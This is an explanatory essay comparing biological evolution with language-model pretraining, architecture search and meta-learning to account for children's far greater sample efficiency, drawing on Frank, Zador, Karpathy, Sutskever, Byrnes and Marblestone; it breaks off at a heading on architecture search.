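# Evolution as pretraining, architecture search or meta-learning: what each comparison explains about fast learning

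## What is being compared: evolution, development and learning in brains and machines

People learn to talk, read and handle unfamiliar tools from much less experience than artificial neural networks need to reach similar skill. This is a difference in sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A common explanation is that evolution partly prepared people for this learning before they were born. Researchers who accept this disagree about how evolution did so, and they usually argue by analogy with machine learning. Some liken evolution to pretraining, a long first phase of training that gives a network general knowledge. Others compare it to an automated search for a good network design, or to a process that tunes how a network learns.

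### The gap in numbers

The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that the speech around a child amounts to at most about a million words a month, and about 100,000 where the child hears little language. Frank later posted the code for the article's graph, *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"* (2024), and its formulas give 12 million to 185 million words by the age of ten. The top figure is generous because it assumes the child reads 250,000 words a week from the age of five; without the reading, it falls to 120 million. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, use a similar range of 10 million to 100 million words in early development.

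A large language model is a network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Frank's comparison used GPT-3, with 500 billion training tokens, and Chinchilla, with about a trillion. Developers now use far more. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of about 10.5 trillion, *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for the larger of two models. Meituan's page for *LongCat-2.0* lists more than 35 trillion. Many companies keep the number secret. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that frontier models use tens to hundreds of trillions.

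The smallest of the four published training sets contains about 57,000 tokens for every word met by the child with the most exposure to language. The largest contains nearly three million for every word met by the child with the least. The gap has widened since 2023. Frank's most literate twenty-year-old had met perhaps 400 million words, and models at the time were trained on at least 1,000 times as much text. Even LLM-jp-4 was trained on more than 10,000 times as much.

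Tokens and words are different units, and developers use different tokenizers (programs that cut text into tokens). Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under the other tokenizers its developers compared. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) also distinguishes the size of a corpus from total exposure. Someone who reads a thousand-word article ten times has a corpus of one thousand words and an exposure of ten thousand. Frank's estimates for children measure exposure, so a bedtime story counts each time a child hears it. These corrections are all far too small to close a 57,000-fold gap.

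The child and the model learn different things, so the ratio of their data is not the ratio of their sample efficiencies. The model has learned law, chemistry and computer code. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it "much more deeply". Frank also notes that researchers give models hard reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help. An exact comparison would require measuring how much data each learner needs to reach the same score on the same test.

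### What word counts leave out

Children learn words together with other experience, such as seeing a dog and pulling its tail while somebody says "dog". Frank lists sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and the sense of one's own body, and adds that much of what children hear comes in conversations they take part in, where adults simplify their speech. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that comparing human "tokens" with a model's may mislead, since people meet language in a rich setting and the model gets only text. Children also choose some of their data, whereas a text corpus is fixed. In a framework by Caroline Rowland and colleagues, described in Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI*, children learn by engaging with the world, and ScienceBlog reports that they seek out the experiences that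 will teach them most.

Patel's essay estimates that sensory input would add tens to hundreds of billions of tokens to the count by adulthood, which would shrink the gap to a factor somewhere in the hundreds or thousands. This estimate is uncertain because there is no agreed rate for converting a second of vision into tokens. Patel doubts that the extra data matters much, because blind people and deaf people reach the same general intelligence without one of the main senses. This is a good argument that no single sense is essential, but a weaker one that the senses combined matter little, because a blind child still hears, touches, moves about and gets answers when she speaks.

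Most of a child's sensory input also arrives without labels. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador mentions a visual question-answering system that learned from more than ten million question-and-answer pairs. A child would have to ask a question every second to get as many. So most of what children learn by looking does not come from matching pictures to names that a teacher supplies.

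### From genome to adult brain

Word counts also leave out what a child is born with. The genome is the set of DNA instructions that an animal inherits, and in humans it is about three billion letters long. Biological evolution changes which genomes are common, because genetic variants spread when they help their carriers survive and reproduce. Development is the process that turns a genome into a body, and in the brain it includes the growth of neurons and their first wiring. Neurons meet at synapses, junctions whose strength can change, and a human brain has roughly 100 trillion of them. The genome is too small to list every synapse, and in Zador's account it holds rules for wiring up a brain instead.

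Lifetime learning then alters synapses in response to experience. It overlaps with development for years, and a skill that first appears months after birth may come from circuits that have just matured, with little learning. Zador describes a case in which biologists could separate the two. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

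Innate structure and learning often contribute to the same ability. Place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, each fire when a rat is in a particular spot, and together they form a map of its surroundings. Rat pups have a working map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to form one is innate. But the cells respond to different spots in each new environment, and every rat has to learn its own maps.

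### The parts of an artificial network

An artificial neural network has rough counterparts to all this. Its weights are the adjustable strengths of its connections, and after training they hold nearly everything the network has learned. The architecture specifies which units exist and which can connect to which. The objective defines what counts as an error or a success, and the learning rule turns each error into small changes to the weights. The training schedule sets what happens at each stage of training, such as which data the network sees and how large the weight changes are.

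The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* has 1.6 trillion weights, but its architecture sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so only 49 billion weights are active at a time. The learning rule is an optimiser called Muon. For most of training, the objective is to predict upcoming tokens. Later the developers switch to reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to increase the reward its outputs receive. The training schedule for LLM-jp-4 starts with 6.3 trillion tokens of broad text, followed by 4.2 trillion from a mixture with more mathematics and code. The LLM-jp-4 developers trained two different architectures on the same mixtures, which comes close to changing only the architecture, although they also set batch sizes and learning rates separately for each model.

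### One notation for both

With these parts in hand, a single expression can describe a brain or a network at the end of its learning:

adult mind = Learn(w0, a, u, r, s; D)

| Symbol | In an artificial network | In a brain |
|---|---|---|
| w0, starting weights | usually random numbers | synapse strengths before experience |
| a, architecture | layers, units, permitted connections | areas, cell types, the pathways between them |
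| u, learning rule | the formula for changing weights | the rules by which synapses strengthen or weaken |
| r, rewards or objectives | the error to reduce or reward to raise | hunger, pain, curiosity and other built-in signals |
| s, schedule | order of data, size of changes over time | when each circuit is open to change |
| D, data | the training set | everything the individual senses and does in life |

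Learning runs step by step. If w(t) stands for the weights after t pieces of experience and d(t) for the next piece, a simple version is

w(t+1) = w(t) + s(t) × u(w(t), d(t); a, r)

Each experience moves the weights in a direction that u computes from the objective, and s(t) sets how far they move. In a brain, s(t) is large for a given circuit during its critical period, a limited stretch of development when experience has a strong and lasting effect.

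Evolution can act directly only on the first five terms. A genome g fixes w0, a, u, r and s, apart from accidents of growth. The individual then lives through some D, and selection favours genomes whose carriers do well on average across the lives they might lead. A genome cannot put this year's slang or the way to the nearest well into D, but it can influence D indirectly, since an inherited taste for novelty or for faces changes what a child goes and looks at. In the notation, that taste belongs to r or w0, and D is still what the child's surroundings provide in response.

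It is hard to say where a machine's lifetime begins, because developers apply Learn more than once. They start from random weights and train on trillions of tokens, and the resulting weights become the w0 of a second, much shorter round on particular tasks. A child's 100 million words should be compared with 35 trillion tokens if the first round is regarded as the model's childhood, but only with the second round if the first is regarded as the model's evolution. Sutskever told Patel that pretraining is an attempt to fill both roles, though it differs greatly from both childhood and evolution.

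The same choice comes up within one human life. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a teenager does not really learn to drive in thirty hours, because the lessons adjust a learner who already has years of experience seeing and moving. Patel answers in an essay that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more data than the teenager, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of experience. In this example, w0 is the teenager's brain on the day of the first lesson, and evolution supplied only part of that brain.

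### Three comparisons and where they overlap

In machine learning, pretraining is a long first phase of training on broad data that sets a network's weights before developers adapt it to particular tasks. Comparing evolution to pretraining emphasizes the initial weights, w0. In this comparison, a newborn's synapses already reflect what its ancestors encountered over millions of years.

Architecture search is an automated search over a network's layout and settings, with the weights learned separately for each layout. The program trains and scores each design, then keeps the design but discards the trained weights. In this comparison, evolution found a, and often r as well, and every child learns the weights from scratch.

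Meta-learning means learning to learn. An outer process adjusts how an inner learner learns, and is evaluated by how well that learner then performs. These processes are usually called the outer loop and the inner loop. Here, the outer loop is evolution over generations, and the inner loop is learning within one lifetime. This comparison stresses either u or the whole package of five terms, with selection based on how well the package learns.

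All three give the learner an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour some solutions over others before there are enough data to choose between them. Zador illustrates the need for one by asking what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10, as would a learner that prefers straight lines, which would need only the first two numbers. A learner free to use any polynomial of degree four can fit all four numbers perfectly and still predict 42, or anything else. Every learner needs some such bias, and a good one lets it learn from less data. The claim that evolution gave people good inductive biases is surely right, but it does not favour any of the three comparisons, because a bias can sit in any of the five inherited terms.

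The comparisons also overlap. Some meta-learning methods keep the learning rule fixed and tune only the starting weights, so that a few ordinary training steps on a new task improve performance a lot. The procedure is meta-learning, but its only output is a w0. Wiring is similarly ambiguous because a connection of strength zero is the same as no connection, so a biologist who finds an inborn pathway may classify it under either a or w0.

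In an interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that nobody knows how to run. Patel objected that evolution supplies the algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining both stores facts and builds circuits for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. If he is right, pretraining can produce something that works like a new learning rule, even though it changes only the weights.

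### A head start is not faster learning

Evolution could make a learner sample-efficient in two ways that are easy to confuse. It could give the learner a head start, which means better performance before any learning but no change in how fast it then learns. Or it could make learning faster, so that the learner improves more per unit of experience from the same starting performance. For example, on a hypothetical task scored out of 100, a learner with neither advantage might start at 20 and gain 2 points an hour. A learner with a head start might start at 50 and also gain 2 points an hour, while a faster learner might start at 20 and gain 5.

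| Hours of practice | Plain learner | With a head start | With faster learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 10 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 15 | 50 | 80 | 95 |
| Hours needed to reach 80 | 30 | 15 | 12 |

Both kinds of help cut the practice needed to reach 80 by half or more. The two learners have the same score at ten hours, so a researcher who tested only then could not tell them apart. Testing them before any practice, or several times along the way, would show the difference. Switching to an unrelated task can also show it. If the 30 extra points came from knowledge of the first task alone, the learner with the head start begins the new task at 20 and needs 30 hours to reach 80, while the fast learner still needs 12, provided that its speed is general.

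Before any data arrive, behaviour depends on w0 and a alone, because u, r and s act only through learning. A head start is therefore evidence about starting weights or architecture. Faster learning could come from any of the five, and w0 can speed up learning without giving a head start. For example, a network whose weights already pick out edges and shapes will score at chance on naming birds until somebody supplies a few names, and then improve quickly.

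Natural selection can favour abilities present at birth because an animal has to eat and escape predators from its first days. Zador imagines one species that has 98 percent of its mature performance at birth and a rival that has 50 percent and needs a month of learning to reach maturity. If their mature performance is equal, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. The second species can have the advantage if the environment changes quickly and learning leads to better mature performance.

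A newborn knows no words, so her vocabulary starts at zero, as an untrained network's does. Whatever evolution contributed to the vocabulary part of the gap must therefore appear as more words learned per word heard.

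## Evolution as pretraining that supplies knowledge

In October 2025, Patel asked Andrej Karpathy why AI should not learn from raw experience, as animals seem to. Patel was presenting the view of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Karpathy answered that animals do not learn that way either. A zebra foal can run after its mother within minutes of birth, and he argued that running is far too complicated to learn that quickly. He concluded that evolution must have some way of "encoding the weights of our neural nets" in DNA, though he said he had no idea how. On this view, much of what looks like learning in a young animal is its brain maturing.

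Karpathy compares evolution to pretraining because both provide a starting point. At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It began with no useful knowledge, so it pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward to learn from. Developers can train such agents now because the agents start from a language model. In a post that MarketNews reprinted, Karpathy calls pretraining "one candidate solution to the cold start problem". Nobody is going to re-run evolution, but training on internet documents can bring billions of weights to a point where reinforcement learning can work. Karpathy calls this "crappy evolution". Karpathy says the resulting models are more like "ghosts" than animals because they come from imitating what people have written.

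### Behaviour that needs no experience

Zador argues that the genome, rather than a clever learning algorithm, accounts for most animal behaviour. Some leading AI researchers, including Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, have suggested that people learn mainly through a powerful algorithm for unlabelled data, but in his view many animals have no time to use one. Spiders hunt from birth, and a colt walks within hours. Many animals function well within twelve days of birth, and some after little more than one. Some reactions are also innate. Blood attracts sharks, fox urine repels rats, and mice react defensively to a shape looming over them.

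Zador's example of burrowing mice is stronger evidence, because biologists could take away the chance to learn. The mice dig like their biological parents even when foster mothers of another species raise them. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* (Hoekstra and Robinson, 2022) describes the experiments. The oldfield mouse digs an entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that rises towards the surface without breaking it. Its laboratory burrows average 40 centimetres, half of which is the entrance tunnel. Its sister species, the deer mouse, digs an entrance tunnel of about 7 centimetres and no escape tunnel. Oldfield mice born in the laboratory dig the full burrow even if they have never touched soil or seen another mouse dig.

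*Evolution and genetics of precocious burrowing behavior in Peromyscus mice* (Metz, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reports that oldfield mice dig their first burrows at 17 days old, a week before weaning. Deer mice start about ten days later. By 19 days, young oldfield mice dig miniature versions of the adult burrow. They are not ahead of deer mice in other behaviours, so faster overall development does not explain the difference.

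The two species can interbreed, and the hybrids dig like oldfield mice. When biologists mate the hybrids with deer mice, the offspring dig burrows of many lengths, from one species' typical length to the other's. Hoekstra and Robinson take this as a sign that several genes each add some length.

Other differences between wild animals are not inherited. Hoekstra and Robinson mention that island and mainland deer mice differ in aggression, but biologists found no heritable difference when they raised the offspring of both in the same laboratory. Biologists therefore need experiments to tell whether a behaviour is innate. Zador's claim about *most* behaviour goes well beyond the cases they have tested this way.

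It is also unclear what a burrowing mouse inherits. All the mice in this genus dig with the same rhythmic movements of the head and limbs, so a gene might lengthen a tunnel by making the mouse want to dig for longer. In the notation above, such a gene would change the rewards, r, rather than add knowledge to the starting weights, w0. The escape tunnel is harder to explain this way, because the mouse has to dig upwards from the nest and stop before it reaches the open air.

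Zador's argument about survival gives a reason to expect animals to inherit skills of this kind. An animal has between a few days and a few years to work out how to feed, fight, flee and mate. If it succeeds, it passes on part of its solution with half its genome. Which parts are useful to inherit depends on what stays the same between generations. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

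Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be just as accurate, or inaccurate, a name for supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples such as pictures of animals with their names. Evolution also extracts regularities from data, but its data are the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and its training signal is the number of offspring each one leaves. An animal's own experience is only a small part of the data behind its behaviour. An artificial network has no ancestors, so its training must supply what an animal gets from both evolution and its own experience. If Zador is right, it is unfair to compare a network's training set with a child's experience alone, because the child also benefits from its ancestors' data.

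All these examples show inherited skill rather than fast learning. A zebra that runs minutes after birth has hardly had to learn to run. Zador also argues that innate wiring serves as scaffolding for rapid learning, but the spiders and colts are not evidence for that claim. Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, so the evidence for inherited skill is strongest in the animals whose learning least needs explaining.

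### Patel's objection and Karpathy's reply

Patel objects that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself, because DNA can hold only so much. A model's weights are in effect its brain, so copying them reproduces the finished product. A sperm and an egg contain no brain, so every new brain has to grow from the instructions in about three gigabytes of DNA. Evolution must therefore pass on something much smaller than a set of trained weights.

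*The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel's later essay, adds that only 1 to 2 percent of the genome codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Patel guesses that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the equivalent of training the weights still happens within each lifetime.

Karpathy conceded that the weights are not in the DNA, that "some miraculous compression" must be involved, and that DNA partly encodes learning algorithms that take over later. But he replied that pretraining both stores facts and builds circuits for in-context learning, because text is full of patterns that a network can continue only by working out the rule behind them. He wants to keep only these circuits, which he calls the "cognitive core". He thinks the knowledge may even do harm, because agents are bad at tasks unlike anything on the internet and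 might do better with less memorized knowledge to fall back on.

This reply saves the comparison by changing its basis. If the valuable product of pretraining is a set of learning procedures, then pretraining resembles evolution because both produce a good learner, and the stored knowledge is a side effect. Patel had already suggested that pretraining might count as similar to evolution because it "teaches meta-learning". This brings Karpathy's position close to the view that evolution is an outer loop that tunes a learner.

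Karpathy may have conceded more than necessary. Patel's argument limits how much knowledge evolution can supply, because the genome is too small to hold a complete list of synapse strengths, but it does not show that evolution supplies none. Mice and rats inherit burrow designs and an aversion to fox urine, which count as knowledge by any ordinary standard. The blogger Zvi replies in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that evolution does provide a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits.

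Zvi also doubts that anyone can separate the cognitive core from knowledge. A version of Zvi with the same raw intelligence but far less knowledge would "effectively be kind of dumb", as young people often are. Karpathy thinks a core might need only about a billion weights, and Zvi predicts this will be too few. A small model that reasoned as well as a large one after losing most of its facts would show that Karpathy is right.

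### Why inheriting wiring is not transfer learning

Zador agrees with Karpathy about the zebra but distinguishes innate wiring from transfer learning, in which developers train a network on one task and use the result as the starting point for another. For example, a network that has learned to tell elephants from giraffes might then be trained to recognize trees or cars. The network for the new task usually inherits all or a large share of the first network's connection strengths. An animal inherits much less, because it gets only the genome's rules for wiring.

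Zador thinks this loss may be useful. A full copy of the weights includes details peculiar to the first task. A short set of rules has no room for most of them, so evolution may favour rules that work in many settings. For example, the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring, although they process very different signals. Zador suggests that a shared basic circuit, with small variations, could support many of the tasks that mammals perform. This would be a more general form of transfer learning that could work across the senses.

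Zador's position therefore supports only part of the pretraining comparison. Evolution puts information about the world into newborn brains, and Zador says this information covers the strengths of connections as well as their layout. But evolution supplies it through compact rules, which is how a designer specifies an architecture.

### Infancy as pretraining

*Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) places pretraining after birth. A foundation model is a large pretrained network that developers can adapt to many tasks. Cusack and colleagues want to explain why human babies are helpless for so long. Chickens and horses walk on the day they are born, while babies typically take a year. According to the traditional explanation, walking upright limits the size of the birth canal and human heads are large, so mothers have to give birth while the baby's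 brain is still immature.

Cusack and colleagues argue that a newborn's brain is not especially immature. They rely on a model of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammal species. The events happen in a similar order in every species, and the model's predicted ages correlate almost perfectly with the observed ones (r = 0.993). Mice are born early in this sequence and sheep late, and humans are born later in it than many other species. Brain scans also show that newborn babies already have many networks in place.

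Babies know very few words before about eight months, so adults cannot teach them much with verbal labels. They can do little, so there are few actions to reward. But their senses give them a lot of information from birth, and sound reaches them even earlier. Cusack and colleagues infer that babies mainly use self-supervised learning, in which a learner finds patterns in its input, for instance by predicting one part from another. The baby builds rich representations of the world that do not yet connect to speech or action, which is why it seems to achieve so little. Later, it can draw on these representations to quickly learn to walk and talk.

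Experiments with simulated bodies suggest that a long passive phase could help even with physical skills. A network that learns to walk from rewards alone has to retrain completely before it can run. Networks that first watch without acting, and later learn from rewards, adapt more easily to several tasks.

Cusack and colleagues raise two difficulties with the proposal. Macaques have a shorter helpless period than humans, but their visual representations appear quite similar. Walking on two legs may also take a long time to master, so babies could be helpless for reasons that have little to do with building representations. A third difficulty is that the boundary between the two phases is blurred. Bergelson and Swingley, whose study Cusack and colleagues cite, found that babies of six to nine months already know the meanings of many common nouns.

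The psychologist Alison Gopnik offers a rival account, in which childhood is a gradual shift from exploring to exploiting what one has found. This can also explain a long unproductive period, but it does not predict a change in the kind of learning when the period ends. Cusack and colleagues, by contrast, expect supervised learning to take over from about the end of the first year, with extra brain regions joining in to classify things and choose actions. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing babies' brain activity at successive ages with the internal activity of self-supervised and supervised networks.

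Even if infancy is pretraining, most of the data gap remains unexplained. The theory could explain why a two-year-old learns a new word so easily, since the child has already had two years of preparation. But Cusack and colleagues estimate that human infants need tens of thousands of times less data and energy for pretraining than machines do. They list the reason for this difference as an open question, along with which inductive biases babies get from their genes. Evolution is therefore still part of the answer, but in a different role, as the source of those biases.

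### Training as evolution and context as a lifetime

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman instead compares training by gradient descent to evolution, and in-context learning to what a person learns in a lifetime. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, measures how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it.

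Buckman also offers a mathematical link. Gradient descent changes a weight w in proportion to the slope of the error L, and under certain assumptions, evolution changes the average value of a trait z in proportion to the slope of fitness F:

change in w = −(step size) × dL/dw

expected change in z ∝ dF/dz

Evolution and pretraining both improve by small local steps. Natural selection is far less efficient than gradient descent because it in effect estimates the slope based on which animals survive and breed, while gradient descent calculates it directly.

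Comparing pretraining to evolution removes several apparent differences between people and machines. A network needs huge amounts of text because its training corresponds to evolution. Its separate phases of training and use correspond to evolution and life in people. Training on a new skill can wipe out an old one, and evolution can do the same (a reader of Buckman's essay points out that our ancestors lost the ability to breathe underwater). A trained model can also learn from an explanation or a few examples in its prompt, as people can.

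Buckman identifies two mismatches between evolution and pretraining. Large language models have more weights than human DNA has letters, and a model at the start of a session can do far more than a newborn baby. Another reader replies that developers use more weights than necessary because dense layers suit the hardware, so comparing the number of weights with the size of the genome may show little. This reply does not address the difference in starting abilities.

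The following table compares the two assignments against the same facts.

| Fact | If training is evolution | If pretraining is infancy |
|---|---|---|
| A zebra runs minutes after birth | Explained as an inherited skill | Not explained |
| A newborn knows no words, but a model knows many at the start of a session | Not explained | Explained, because the baby has not had its pretraining |
| A model trains on far more text than a child hears | Explained if the text replaces ancestral experience | Not explained |
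| A trained model can learn from examples in a prompt | Explained as lifetime learning | Explained as quick adaptation after pretraining |
| People keep what they learn for years | Poorly explained, because a context is temporary | Explained, because both kinds of learning leave lasting changes |

The third row favors Buckman. Much of the text in a training set covers things that no ancestor could have passed on through DNA, such as chemistry and French spelling. People have to learn these during their lives, so at least part of the training data belongs on the lifetime side of the comparison, and only the rest could stand in for evolution.

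The last row matters because what people learn during their lives has to last. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. In the interview with Karpathy, Patel estimated that this model stores about 0.07 bits per token in its weights during training, and about 320 kilobytes per token when it reads a prompt, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. By that comparison, in-context learning, which Buckman matches to a human lifetime, is closer to the few things a person has in mind at one moment.

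### Pretraining as both, or as neither

Ilya Sutskever sees pretraining as an attempt to fill the roles of both childhood and evolution, but he told Patel in November 2025 that it has no human counterpart. He said that a fifteen-year-old would not make the mistakes that models make. He also thought that evolution might have an advantage over pretraining in what it provides.

In *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei places pretraining between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. A language model begins with random weights, whereas a human brain begins with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. So pretraining has to supply some of what people inherit through evolution, as well as some of what they learn. This view fits all the facts in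 the table reasonably well, but partly because it is so loose. A process somewhere between evolution and learning could need almost any amount of data.

Patel's objection applies to any version of the comparison in which pretraining makes up for the evolution that a machine never had. If it did, a pretrained model should learn its next skill with about as little help as a person needs. But *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while developers pay at least hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes for each skill they add to a model. Patel similarly asked Amodei why companies build special training environments for using Slack if models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that these environments are not meant to teach each skill separately. GPT-1 trained on a narrow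 range of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalise, and Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course.

Amodei and Patel are partly talking about different kinds of learning. Amodei's best evidence is that models often adapt after a few examples within a prompt. Patel's is how much training it takes to teach models something by changing their weights. People can learn both temporary and lasting skills quickly, so Patel's objection stands for lasting skills, even if pretraining has gone a long way towards matching human speed on temporary ones.

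Sutskever's own account is narrower. He thinks evolution supplied a small amount of extremely useful information, and that the case for this is strong in vision, hearing and movement. At five, he liked cars and could probably recognise them well enough to drive, though he spent most of his time at home and had seen little variety. He doubts that evolution also explains ability in mathematics and coding, because both are too recent.

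Sutskever's other example is emotion. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever suggests that emotions help to do this in people, and that evolution hard-coded them. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. A working value function would also help to explain how a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, since the learner can tell straight away how badly it is going.

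Emotions are fairly simple, so they could fit in a small genome, and Sutskever thinks their simplicity makes them useful in a world so different from the one they evolved in. They can also mislead, as hunger does where food is plentiful. The case of the brain-damaged man suggests that an adult needs emotions to make decisions, but it is limited evidence that evolution supplied them, because it cannot show how much of them was inherited. Still, if Sutskever is right, an important part of what evolution gave people is a way of judging how they are doing, rather than knowledge of the world or a set of pretrained weights. He is unsure whether a model could get the same thing from pretraining.

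## Evolution as a search over architectures and reward functions

If Sutskever is right about emotions, evolution gave people a reward function (r in the notation above) rather than trained weights. A broader version of this idea treats the whole genome as source code that evolution wrote for building and training a brain. On this view, each person's synapses reach useful strengths only through that person's own experience.

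Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares a person with a program that learns to play Pac-Man:

| In a person | In a Pac-Man program |
|---|---|
| The genome | The repository of code for training and running the agent |
| Learning within a lifetime | The training run |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

Evolution does not appear in the table because engineers do its job when they write the code. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was arguing against the forecast that people would build human-level AI by running a huge automated search to discover how the AI should learn, as natural selection did with the brain. He did not deny that natural selection designed the brain, but he expected engineers to write the learning algorithm themselves and use automated search mainly to tune its hyperparameters, which are settings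 such as the number of layers or the size of each weight change. He has since said that evolution is much closer to a search over architectures, hyperparameters and reward functions than to pretraining.

Byrnes also suggests why such a search would produce learners. Suppose a program has to read a biology textbook and then take a quiz. It can pass by learning from the book, or by starting with the contents already in its weights. The more of the book its weights already contain, the less it gains from being able to learn. The genome is far too small to hold everything an adult knows about the world, so evolution could not build in all that knowledge and had to produce people who learn. Like Patel's argument from the size of DNA, this allows for inherited knowledge that takes up little space.

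### What a layout can do without stored knowledge

Some neuroscientists now describe the brain in terms of the three things engineers choose when they build a neural network: its architecture, its learning rule and its objective. Genes need not specify that a particular neuron responds to faces, for example. That response could result from a general learning rule working on a particular architecture with a particular objective.

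A layout can greatly speed up learning without containing facts about particular objects. For example, a layer of 100 units, one for each pixel position in a 10-by-10 greyscale image, might have to learn to detect vertical edges. If the layer is fully connected, every unit has a weight for every pixel, plus one adjustable offset. A designer can reduce the number of free parameters in two steps. The first is to connect each unit only to the 3-by-3 patch around its position, with a border of blank pixels so that units at the edge have a full patch. The second is to have all 100 units share nine weights and one offset, which gives a convolutional layer with a single filter.

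| Layer | Calculation | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100 × 100 weights + 100 offsets | 10,100 |
| Local patches, separate weights | 100 × 9 weights + 100 offsets | 1,000 |
| Convolutional | 9 weights + 1 offset | 10 |

Using small patches assumes that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones. Sharing the weights assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. For a 100-by-100 image, the fully connected layer would need just over 100 million parameters, while the convolutional layer would still need only ten parameters. Practical networks use many filters in many layers, but sharing weights across small patches reduces their parameter count in the same way.

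Suppose all the edges in the training pictures are in the top left corner. The convolutional layer learns one edge detector and can use it in the bottom right without more training. The fully connected layer learns nothing about edges in the bottom right, because the units for that corner have their own weights. The convolutional layer also uses 100 patches from every picture to adjust the same ten numbers.

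Before training, those ten numbers are random and the layer detects nothing useful, but it learns faster. Byrnes compares people's inborn biases to those of a convolutional network, which learns local patterns more easily than others but still has to learn them. In a later online discussion, someone suggested that the brain's inborn wiring amounts to pretraining because it strongly limits what each area can learn. Byrnes replied that nobody calls choosing a convolutional network pretraining, even though that choice also strongly limits what the network will learn.

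The saving depends on the assumptions being true. If somebody scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, the convolutional layer would lose its advantage, but the fully connected layer would learn as well as before because it never used information about which pixels were neighbours. So the convolutional architecture reflects a fact about images, but a very general one that takes only a line or two of code to express.

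### Objectives that evolution may have written

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, put more weight on objectives, which they call cost functions. They propose that the brain optimises cost functions, that these differ between brain areas and change as a child develops, and that this optimisation happens within specialised structures. They argue that a generic algorithm for finding patterns in a child's unlabelled data would not necessarily learn what a person needs in the order they need it. Evolution could solve this by finding a sequence of cost functions that lets each circuit learn the right skill from fairly little data.

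In one of their examples, face recognition, an area of the brain might first learn to detect faces using a crude inborn rule, such as two dots above a line. It could then learn to tell expressions apart, using error signals from areas that deal with social rewards. Similarly, a duckling forms a template of its parent soon after hatching, which then gives it goals that help it learn other skills, such as foraging. Young songbirds seem to learn by comparing their own song with a memory of a tutor's. In each case the genome would supply a way to evaluate the animal's attempts, and the animal would learn the rest from experience.

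Marblestone and colleagues also suggest that evolution kept the cost functions separate from the method of optimising them. If the whole cortex uses one general learning algorithm, an improvement to that algorithm helps every area. A change to one area's cost function can improve that area without disturbing the others. Engineers benefit from the same separation, since they can apply deep learning to a new problem by changing the cost function and keeping the optimiser. In an interview with Patel, Marblestone compared the brain's many cost functions to "a lot of Python code" that generates a curriculum for each part of the brain.

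These are hypotheses, and Marblestone and colleagues call the separation an open question. Their best evidence comes from the fly, in which twenty types of dopamine neuron connect to distinct compartments of a brain structure called the mushroom body and train separate classifiers of smells there. Some of the wiring in the fly's smell system is genetically specified, some is effectively random, and some is learned. The fly shows that a brain can have many inborn training signals, but not that the human cortex works the same way. Marblestone and colleagues propose testing for a suspected cost function by disturbing a circuit's synapses and seeing whether the circuit returns to the state that the function predicts.

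Evolved objectives also blur the contrast with pretraining. A rule that detects two dots above a line contains information about faces, even if every weight in the area it trains starts out random. Byrnes and Zador could both accept such a rule, although Byrnes would call it part of the training code and Zador would call it innate knowledge.

### How machines search for architectures

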